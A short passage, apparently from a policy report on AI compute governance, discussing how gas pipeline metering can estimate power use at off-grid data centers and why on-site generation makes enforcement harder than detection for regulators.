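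Measurements of gas flow can partly replace electricity meter readings. A site that uses 1 GW from turbines with 40% efficiency burns about 205,000 MMBtu of gas a day, and the pipeline company measures the flow for billing. This gives a less precise estimate of power use, because a plant with 60% efficiency would produce 1.5 GW from the same gas. Trucked-in gas is harder to track, but a gigawatt site would need far too much of it to run that way for long.

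On-site power weakens enforcement more than it weakens detection. A utility can cut off a customer on the grid, and some grid operators require the equipment to do so remotely. To stop an off-grid site, a government would have to suspend its air permit, interrupt its gas supply or order the owner to shut it down, and the owner could challenge each of these in court while the servers kept running. Because 22 manufacturers sell equipment for off-grid power, it is also harder to limit compute by restricting the supply of generators. The supply of advanced chips is much more concentrated, and on-site power doesn't change that.
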